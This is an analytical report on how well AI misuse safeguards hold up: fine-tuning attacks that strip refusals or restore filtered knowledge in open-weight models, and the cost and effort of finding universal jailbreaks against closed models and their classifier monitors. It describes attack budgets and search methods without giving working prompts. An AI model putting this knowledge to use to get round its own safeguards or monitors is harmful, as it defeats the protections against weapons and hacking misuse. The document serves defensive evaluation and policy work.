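The absence of evidence of misuse is only weak reassurance, because outsiders can't see what a person asks a model on a private computer. Police who seize the computer can find out which models are on it, so evidence may eventually emerge in court. But as Hadley notes, arrests and prosecutions reflect what people did months or years earlier, and most of the models in 10a Labs' later counts have been available for about a year at most.

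## Safeguards designed to survive tampering

Ordinary safety training is easy to remove, but developers did not design it to withstand changes to the weights, so its weakness does not show that every safeguard must be as weak. To build safeguards that last, some researchers train the model so that later harmful training fails. Others filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing the model's refusals does not expose dangerous knowledge. Filtering has held up better, but testers with the right data have cheaply undone it too. A developer can also assume that the safeguards will fail and measure, before release, what the model could do without them.

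### What it means to resist tampering

Since enough further training will undo any safeguard, researchers can only ask how much an attacker gets for a given budget. Let θ be the released weights and B the budget, which covers data, training steps and money. An attack a turns θ into new weights a(θ). If H measures harmful capability and U measures general usefulness, the attacker can recover

R(B) = max H(a(θ)), over all attacks a that cost at most B and leave U(a(θ)) ≥ (1 − ε) · U(θ)

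where ε is the share of the model's usefulness that the attacker is willing to lose. A safeguard resists tampering up to budget B if R(B) stays well below what the same budget would get from an unprotected model.

The budget comes from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They assume an attacker who has full access to the weights but only enough computing power for, say, 500 training steps. (In one step, the training program adjusts the weights once after processing a batch of examples.) The condition on usefulness comes from Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, who set ε at 10% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without such a limit, an attack can look successful when it has mostly broken the model. In one of their runs, a tampered model readily answered harmful requests, but its score on the general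 test had fallen from 59% to 18%, so its answers would have been of little use.

R(B) is a maximum over all possible attacks, but testers can try only some of them. The worst result they find is therefore a lower bound on R(B), since an untried attack might do better on the same budget. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) concede this about their own tests in *Deep Ignorance*.

A defence can also fail when the attacker has a larger budget. Hossain and colleagues score answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complies. They tuned a defence called Booster against a weak attack, which had at most 64 steps and mostly harmless training data. On one model with 8 billion parameters, the defence cut the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After a full-strength attack, the score with the same defence was at least 0.82.

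Step counts are also hard to compare, because a step can involve a handful of examples or thousands. An attack's financial cost is a better measure of who could carry it out, but until recently few researchers reported it.

### Training a model to resist further training

Tamirisa and colleagues' method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), makes the attack part of the training. It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and simulates an attack of 64 steps. It then checks how well the attacked copy handles dangerous material, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would produce a less capable copy. It repeats this up to 750 times with varied attacks. The aim is to find weights from which an attacker's training leads nowhere. Formally, TAR looks for the θ that minimises

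λ₁ · E[L_harm(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

The first term is an average over the simulated attacks, and L_harm is small when the attacked copy does badly on dangerous material. L_retain is small when the model keeps its ordinary abilities. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts.

For dangerous knowledge, TAR uses an L_harm that pushes the attacked copy towards complete uncertainty about the next token, and in simulations this eventually held for the whole attack. When L_harm instead rewarded the defender for making the attacker's error as large as possible, the first few steps of an attack went badly, but the attack then recovered.

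The early results looked impressive. Tamirisa and colleagues used a multiple-choice test called WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which covers expert knowledge close to weapons knowledge without being dangerous itself. Random guessing scores 25%. These are the scores of Meta's Llama 3 8B, as percentages:

| Subject | No defence | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks (average) | General knowledge without TAR | General knowledge with TAR |
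|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

After the same attacks, the biosecurity score rose back to between 61% and 66% with the four other defences tested. TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 64% of the time with TAR and 73% with ordinary safety training.

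The table also shows that TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 11 points. The figures after attacks are averages over as many as 26 attacks, whereas a real attacker would use whichever worked best. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR held up less well against some kinds of attack not used in its training, but they expected later work to fix this easily.

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR later in 2024 and found it fragile. O'Brien and colleagues summarise that work and a second re-test as showing that TAR struggled to resist further training and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and others that found the same pattern across the field. Inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the best defences last several hundred when other people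 attack them.

In February 2026, Hossain and colleagues released TamperBench, which tests models and defences in the same way. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, trying 40 settings of each attack, much as a persistent attacker would. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened against attack. On every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 while the model kept at least 90% of its general score. Unprotected models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached harmfulness scores of 0.86 to 0.90.

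TAR did best among the hardened versions, lowering the worst score by 0.12. But it also cut the general score from about 45% to 18% before anyone attacked the model. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences themselves to three models. On two of the models, four of the defences left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level. Two other defences reduced Llama 3's general-ability scores to below 10% and still allowed average harmfulness of at least 0.70. In preliminary tests, larger models were no better protected. Harmfulness reached 0.93 in Llama 3 70B under an attack that took the 8B version to 0.83. This is some evidence against the view that refusals get harder to remove as models grow, though it covers only two larger models.

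Kuo, Smith and Yadav reported in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) that simple attacks raised the success rate of harmful requests to models protected by TAR and a newer defence from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that tamper-resistant defences fail partly because, like ordinary safety training, they come after pretraining and hide knowledge rather than remove it.

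### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Data filtering intervenes earlier, during pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues tested it by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in how much biology their training data contained.

The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for listed terms connected with biological threats. Most documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data. For the last part of training, the weaker version of the filter used a small classifier to decide which of the remaining documents to remove. The stronger version removed all of them, about 8% to 9% of the total. This was imprecise, since a harmless article about a hospital infection could easily contain two of the terms. Filtering took little computing power, and even the classifier used less than 1% of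 the amount needed for training.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. They did much worse on questions related to biological threats, and scored no better than chance on the harder version of that test. Anyone who always picks the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model did not see the options together.

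They then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best defences added after pretraining. Further training on harmless data made no difference to the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading defence added after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

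In the study's announcement (University of Oxford, 2025), Casper said the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper is more careful, noting that 10,000 steps of further training is not very much in absolute terms, because anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. The attack used less than 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining.

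In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, AISI researchers and others (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) have since calculated that one of these attack runs needs about ten hours on a single data-centre processor, or $50, and that reversing the filtering would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues present the 10,000 steps as an attack that their models withstood, while Maiwald and colleagues treat them as roughly what it takes to recover the lost performance. On either reading, computing power is not much of an obstacle.

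Getting good training data may be a bigger obstacle for attackers. WMDP's questions and accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble good training material. They kept the documents they had removed private, but they also say that nobody knows how good the material has to be for an attack to work.

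### When the missing information is in the prompt

An attacker may be able to get around filtering without retraining the model, by putting the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, because they could still understand and use facts they had not learned in training. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself.

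Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the abstracts, so the two defences complement each other. However, none of the models withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text.

How much this matters depends on what the user could have done alone. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, so can a person, so the model adds little. This argument is convincing for single facts, but less so for a model that can read fifty papers and work out which of their methods apply to a particular problem, which is closer to the help a novice would need. Their models were much too weak to test this. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered version could answer half of the WMDP biology questions.

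Filtering also does little about behaviour that doesn't depend on specific facts. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that their models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model can be rude, or willing to help with a crime, without specific knowledge, whereas it can't name a mutation it has never come across. They also tried teaching a model false biology in place of what they had removed, but this worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the model's score on the dangerous questions.

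Results from companies are more modest. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. The filtering preserved useful abilities and reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, so the filtered model probably kept most of its advantage over guessing on that test.

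### Filtering in protein models

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, explains that developers rely on it for open-weight models such as Evo 2. These models are small, so modifying them takes little computing power, and misuse could help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

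In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues published the first study of how well filtering survives tampering in such models across a range of sizes. They trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the models learn by predicting hidden amino acids. The researchers trained some models on the whole collection of proteins and others on versions with viral proteins removed. In the strictest version, they also removed closely related proteins from other organisms, for a total of 4.8% of the collection.

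Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left them almost exactly as good at predicting other proteins. The effect grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, unfiltered models improved considerably at judging how a mutation affects a viral protein, while filtered models made only 36% of that improvement. On non-viral proteins, filtered models made 99% of the improvement that unfiltered models did.

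But the protection was uneven across virus families. Most of the loss in performance came from retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had predicted best. For several other families, filtering had little or no clear effect on the mutation test.

The filtering was also cheap to reverse. Fine-tuning, or further training, on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre processor, and cost $47 to $79. The recovered model was slightly worse at other proteins, but this loss was small compared with what the attacker gained. In its summary of the study, AISI describes filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

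Recovery costs more for larger models. In tests by Maiwald and colleagues, the largest model was about 4.6 times the size of the next one and cost three to six times as much to restore. If cost rose in proportion to size, restoring a model a thousand times larger would cost less than $80,000. This suggests that cost would not become a serious obstacle for much larger models, as Maiwald and colleagues think it could. The extrapolation is very rough, however, and a study of small language models found a different relationship between size and the amount of training needed.

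The low price also depends on the attacker having the missing data, which is realistic for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering may need to be combined with controls on access to the models or the data. Controls on data look worthwhile because they found that a model that had not seen a family of viruses generally did not learn about it from other families.

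The study is limited because the researchers trained each model only once and used a single architecture. They measured how well the models predict proteins, which doesn't directly show whether anyone could do harm with them. They also tested only one kind of attack, and ones that need fewer resources may exist.

Another approach concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model during training, so that the developer can remove that part before release. The developer could then publish the reduced model and offer the complete one to trusted users. Maiwald and colleagues mention experiments on language models of up to 5 billion parameters. Anyone who downloads the reduced model can still train it further, so the same question about data applies.

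### Assuming the safeguards will fail

A developer that doesn't trust any of these defences can modify the model as a capable attacker would, then test the result. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good infrastructure and a budget of millions of dollars, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch. They then trained the model as that attacker might, using OpenAI's best internal methods.

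The researchers first reduced the model's refusals to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. They then trained two versions to be as good as possible, one at biology with access to a web browser and the other at hacking. They compared these with three leading open-weight models and OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. For biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

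In biology, tampering made a large difference. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the tampered version outscored human experts. The tampered version still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training for that task. It beat o3 by a single point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and scored lower on the rest. On most of those tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

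Training for hacking achieved very little. Scores on the hardest competition puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and remained below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model failed completely unless the testers gave it hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk but would not advance the frontier much, and OpenAI released it partly for that reason. The test doesn't depend on any safeguard working, and it is much more informative than the released model's refusal rate, which developers had usually reported.

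Like any such test, OpenAI's gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, so its value depends on how well OpenAI attacked its own model. Wallace and colleagues say that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by giving the model the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in a reassuring result, though it brought in SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, for some of the biology tests. Those tests put the tampered model about level with o3 on average.

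Another limitation is that the test used 2025 methods, and the weights will still be available when people have better methods. Comparing each release with the models already available can also justify a long series of small increases in risk. Wallace and colleagues warn that such a series could make open-weight models dangerous without any single release looking reckless, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well.

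Few developers seem to test this way. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), written shortly before OpenAI published its study, found no public sign that leading developers of open-weight models were running comprehensive tests with the safeguards removed. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 shows that some developers now check for dangerous abilities before publishing, but it doesn't show that they test tampered versions.

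### Refusals, knowledge and skill

Most of the defences in TamperBench protect the model's refusals, which an attacker can remove without teaching the model anything. Filtering keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model, so an attacker has to find the missing material and put it back. Worst-case testing doesn't make the model harder to tamper with, but it can give the developer a reason not to publish it. Of the three approaches, only testing still helps if the attacker has plenty of money and data, provided the developer acts on the result.

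None of these methods removes general skills, such as writing programs, using tools or working through a long problem. A developer could in principle leave those skills out too, but then few people would want the model.

Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking. Much of what a model could add to a biological attack is specialised knowledge, which appears in a fairly small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues removed every document their list flagged, and the models still did well on other subjects. Hacking draws far more on ordinary programming. A model finds flaws by reading code closely and running tests, and it learns to do both from the same material that teaches it to repair software. A filter broad enough to remove the skill would ruin the model for programming, its main commercial use.

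OpenAI's experiment supports this. When gpt-oss failed at hacking, it was usually because of general weaknesses such as managing its time badly, misusing tools or giving up too soon on a promising approach. It rarely failed for lack of a fact it could have looked up, and browsing the web helped in only about 4% of cases. Every improvement in a model's ability to carry out long tasks should therefore make it better at hacking, whatever its developer filtered out.

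Because gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests and further training hardly improved its scores, the released model already showed nearly the full extent of its hacking ability. Tests of an unaltered open-weight model may therefore be more informative about hacking than about biology, where refusals can hide most of what the model can do.

The contrast is not absolute, because biology also takes skill, as gpt-oss's trouble with laboratory procedures shows, and filtering doesn't remove general problem-solving ability. Some filters also remove too little. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological data in gpt-oss's pretraining, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Halving the data probably leaves most of the facts in it, because important facts tend to appear in many documents.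 O'Brien and colleagues got their result by removing all the flagged documents.

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with good reasons to want it. A protein model that can't evaluate mutations in viruses is less useful for designing vaccines. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed model can make up for this by supplying the missing documents to users it trusts. The publisher of an open-weight model can't limit the documents to those users.

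## How much effort it takes to jailbreak a closed model

To get a dangerous answer from a closed model, someone has to find an input that gets past all the safeguards at once, using an account that the developer can close. The effort this takes varies enormously. One group's estimates of the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for leading models on sale in July 2026 range from $58 to more than $14,200. Yet skilled testers have jailbroken some of the best-defended models within hours.

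### What the layers add

When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, it wrote that no single safeguard is enough against determined misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in July, describes the layers of safeguards for the largest version, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests. While the model writes an answer, small classifiers read its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token. If the activations look suspicious, the system pauses the output until a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. Another fast classifier sorts messages by topic and passes those about hacking or dangerous biology and chemistry to a slower model, which checks whether the answer breaks OpenAI's rules and can block it. Other software looks for patterns across conversations. OpenAI can restrict or ban an account that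 repeatedly sets off these systems.

With a refusing model and a set of monitors, a harmful answer reaches the user only if both fail:

P(answer gets out) = P(model complies) × P(monitors miss it, given that the model complied)

In OpenAI's tests, Sol without its monitors responded unsafely to 5.7% of the most severe biology prompts. The monitors missed 5.2% of harmful biology content in a different test set, which OpenAI had made deliberately hard. If the two failed independently, about 0.3% of such requests would succeed. But attackers look for inputs on which both fail, and the 0.3% estimate doesn't apply to those. OpenAI trains the refusals and the classifiers separately to make such inputs rarer. In hacking, the monitors missed 19.4% of the test set.

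Layered safeguards also make searching for a jailbreak risky, because each failed attempt leaves a record that may count against the account. One successful jailbreak is often not enough. OpenAI expects that someone making a biological weapon would need repeated help with problems, and that a serious hacking operation would take dozens to hundreds of exchanges. Finding a new jailbreak for each exchange would soon become impractical, so testers concentrate on universal ones.

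Some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured this for two attacks that Anthropic's testers had used. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions without an attack, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. But developers can't rely on this loss, because the best jailbreak that OpenAI's automated testing found for Sol barely affected its hacking ability. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in a benchmark with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

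### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on one of these layers, its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a written description of what the model may and may not discuss.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the method and reported thousands of hours of attacks by human testers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the early system added 23% to the computing needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

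Anthropic then had people attack the system again and rebuilt it in stages. Testers had to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight weapons-related questions. A language model graded each answer against a list of points, and the answer counted as harmful if it covered at least half as many points as an unprotected model's answer. A strategy that worked on more than five of the questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

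The old design judged the user's input and the model's output separately. The exchange classifier that replaced it reads the output together with the input. A two-stage version then reduced the compute needed by running a lightweight classifier on all traffic and sending only about a tenth of it to a better one. Only the second classifier can cause a refusal, so many false alarms from the first are acceptable.

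| System | Queries from testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The exchange classifier's better rate could be luck, because at the old rate, testers would have found only about four vulnerabilities in that many queries. The two-stage result makes luck less likely, although those testers had different questions and a different payment scheme.

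Four of the jailbreaks against the old design worked on all eight questions, and testers reported that these took an average of 27 hours to find. Against the exchange classifier, testers found only one such jailbreak, after 100 hours. Even against the old design, testers sent more than 50,000 queries for each vulnerability they found. An attacker who sent that many questions about weapons from an ordinary account would be hard to overlook.

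The final version, which Anthropic described in January 2026, also uses classifiers that read the model's activations. It flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and some of those flags may have been correct. The activation classifiers need very little extra computing because the model computes the activations anyway. The final version needed less than a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computing. The exchange classifier had needed about 50% more than the old design, so if the old design still added 23% to computing, the final version adds less than 1%. A developer therefore has little financial reason to leave such a safeguard out.

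In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got the final version to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. This doesn't rule out an attack that gets half the detail, which was the standard Cunningham and colleagues applied to the old design. Testers paid through Anthropic's bounty programme had also failed to find a fully detailed universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme then found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

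### Expert hours at AISI

Anthropic's figures cover only its own products, but UK AISI has tested the safeguards of several companies, usually with their cooperation. It measures how long its experts need to find a strong universal jailbreak. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI reported finding one in every system it had tested. The answers it obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

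AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert using an already public attack took about 10 minutes to get the first to answer requests related to biological misuse. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

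That description goes a little beyond the evidence. AISI does not name the two systems, which may come from different companies. Xander Davies, whose team does this testing, said in a talk that some providers' latest models took his team about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*). A tenfold difference between providers could account for much of the 40-fold difference between the two systems. The comparison does show that a developer could make a model far harder to jailbreak by 2025, but two measurements are not enough to establish a rate of improvement.

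A single model's safeguards can also be stronger against some requests than others. Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Developers have put most of their effort into biology, and some add monitors that cover only biology. A subject with few innocent uses is also easier to block than a subject like hacking, which has many. AISI found that some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak, even within a defended category.

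More capable models were only slightly harder to attack in a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, with how often attacks on them succeeded. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness, much too little to explain a 40-fold change. AISI attributes strong safeguards mainly to the money and effort that developers put into them. A more capable model should be better at recognising what a user is trying to do, but it may be easier to attack if the weaker model monitoring it can't follow everything it does.

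Later jailbreaks for hacking took a similar number of hours. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in tasks where the model acts over many steps.

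### What expert hours say about ordinary attackers

The attack took seven hours for someone who breaks safeguards for a living, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar one. Testers also sometimes have help that ordinary customers don't get. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let AISI see the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the model that judges the answers, and the classifiers' decisions as they happened. An ordinary attacker sees only whether an answer arrived and, if it didn't, has to guess which layer stopped it.

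AISI's times also measure only how long it took to find a jailbreak, not whether a novice could understand the model's answers or act on them. AISI warns that a model's compliance may not be a good measure of risk.

The times are also less reassuring because whoever finds a universal jailbreak can share it with people who could not have found one, and because a hostile government or a well-funded criminal group can employ its own experts and give them months. The 10-minute jailbreak used an attack that was already public, so a beginner might have managed it almost as quickly as an expert. Beginners are at a much greater disadvantage when a model requires a new attack.

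The times are also hard to compare across years because attackers are learning. OpenAI notes that outside testers learn more about its safeguards with each launch. If they needed six hours for last year's model and six for this year's, the safeguards may have improved along with the testers. Davies himself calls time a "pretty rough metric". He expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences do, and thinks developers are a long way from stopping dedicated attackers.

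### The cost of an automated search

FAR.AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, tried to replace expert judgement with a procedure it could repeat on every model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for the week of 13 July 2026. The researchers collected 67 known jailbreaking techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. They tested each model with 1,000 random combinations, then with 500 that experts had put together from the same techniques.

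The attacks covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive weapons, and hacking. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area. Four developers' leading models gave very different results:

| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
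|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

In simplified form, the cost of finding a jailbreak is

cost = c / p

where c is the cost of trying one attack and p is the share of attacks that turn out to be universal. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random attacks worked, so an attacker would need about 16 attempts on average. On Gemini 3.1 Pro they would need about 56. The full calculation also corrects for jailbreaks that largely duplicate one another.

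When no attack works, the formula can't give a cost, because p might be zero, though it might also just be small. If 0.3% of all possible attacks worked on a model, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss them all about one time in twenty. The experiment can therefore set a minimum cost but not a maximum. Finding a jailbreak this way might cost far more than $14,200, or it might be impossible.

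The dollar figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Someone starting from nothing would pay more, and an expert would pay less. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. The experts did better mostly in the areas where random search had already succeeded, which suggests a cheap automated test is a good way for developers to find a model's weakest areas. Grok's safeguards were weakest against hacking requests, where a universal jailbreak cost $24 to find, according to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

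The leaderboard results support AISI's conclusion that robustness depends on what developers choose to defend. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5 was no more robust than Grok 4.3 in the other four areas, and less robust in some. Timm and colleagues say that publicly described defences already in use at other companies would have stopped the successful attacks.

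Attackers can also choose among models. If several are good enough for the task, they can pick the one that is cheapest to jailbreak, so the $14,200 cost of jailbreaking Claude Fable 5 doesn't prevent an attack that Grok 4.5 could assist. AISI's experts broke open-weight models about as fast as the closed models with the weakest safeguards. Strong safeguards on a closed model therefore do the most good when the model can do something that its less protected competitors can't.

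### Two results for GPT-5.6 Sol

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests on the model, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing attacks that exploit them, and they appeared to leave its abilities intact. OpenAI reported AISI's findings in its system card.

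FAR.AI and AISI were testing for different things. FAR.AI ran a fixed set of attacks and left out methods that repeatedly test the target and adjust the attack to its responses, because these are more complex and expensive. AISI's experts worked interactively and could see how the safeguards had judged each attempt. Learning from failed attempts may let an attacker succeed where prepared attacks fail.

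The tests also took place at different times. AISI reported jailbreaks to OpenAI over several rounds before the launch, and OpenAI changed the safeguards as it worked to close those gaps. FAR.AI tested the model after these changes, in the week following its release on 9 July. AISI nevertheless expected more testing to find similar jailbreaks.

GPT-5.5 also resisted all of FAR.AI's attacks, although AISI had earlier jailbroken it in six hours. At an assumed $300 an hour for the expert's time, that would have cost $1,800, about an eighth of the $14,200 minimum FAR.AI gives for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That minimum therefore applies to only one method of searching, and a skilled person may find a jailbreak for less.

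Testers can also find more jailbreaks by using more computing power. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an NVIDIA A100, an older data-centre processor, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1 an hour, this would cost over $700,000, or about fifty times FAR.AI's minimum. With the best jailbreak OpenAI found, the model solved 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark while the safeguards were running. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the model solved none of the tasks with the same jailbreak.

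These results suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol was well protected against people who copy and recombine known techniques, but still vulnerable to experts with an inside view of its safeguards. Most people with harmful intentions probably fall between these two groups, and neither test measures how long they would need to jailbreak the model. A useful experiment would give equally skilled experts the same model, half with the inside view and half with ordinary accounts that could be banned.

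### Bounties and claims of quick success

Companies also pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, which brings in a wider range of people than a government institute can employ. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), OpenAI handles jailbreaks through occasional private campaigns, which researchers have to apply to join. It has run these on biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Its public Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks and rewards reports of other problems, such as hostile text that takes control of an AI agent.

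Companies have a sensible reason to keep these campaigns private, since a public report of a working jailbreak would help attackers. But outsiders learn little from a private campaign unless the company publishes how many people took part, how long they worked and how often they failed. If nobody claimed the prize, the safeguards may have been strong, or few skilled people may have tried. Anthropic's published hours and query counts are therefore more informative, even though Anthropic collected them itself.

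At the other extreme, some people announce online soon after a launch that they have broken a new model. Davies thinks these posts cause some of the public confusion about jailbreaks. Someone may get a model to write something offensive within minutes, even if its developer has protected it well against requests about biological weapons. The post is then true, but it isn't evidence that anyone has broken the protections the developer worked hardest on.

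Companies that sell AI security products have a further reason to exaggerate, because alarm about a new model is good for business. A company that claims to have broken a model within minutes of its launch may be correct, but a screenshot of one answer does not prove it. An independent tester would need to repeat the attack on the version customers use, with all its system-level safeguards running, and try it on a range of requests the claimant had not chosen. An expert would have to check that the answers were accurate and that asking plainly would not have been an easier way to get them. The reported time should also include the time the claimant spent preparing the attack on earlier models.

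Such a check can stay confidential if the claimant gives the attack to the developer or to AISI, either of which can confirm whether it works without publishing it. The count of attempts should include failures. Someone who tries 200 approaches and reports only the one that worked has found a real weakness but has not shown how hard it was to find.

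## How quickly jailbreaks are patched, and how long they stay usable

A jailbreak of a closed model works only until the developer blocks it. How long that takes depends on whether the developer learns of the jailbreak, how serious its staff think it is, and whether their fix also blocks close variants. No developer publishes systematic figures on how long its patches take, so the evidence consists of a few studies of known jailbreaks and some individual cases. The best-documented case is that of Claude Fable 5, in which Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether there was much to fix.

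### From discovery to repair

Someone who finds a jailbreak can keep it for private use, sell it, post it online or report it to the developer. Private use probably keeps it working longest, because the developer has to discover it without help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks for hacking. Developers can search their records for such use. For Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days to study and counter jailbreaks, which it admits was unpopular with customers. But someone who asks a handful of questions from an ordinary account leaves far less evidence than a tester who sends thousands.

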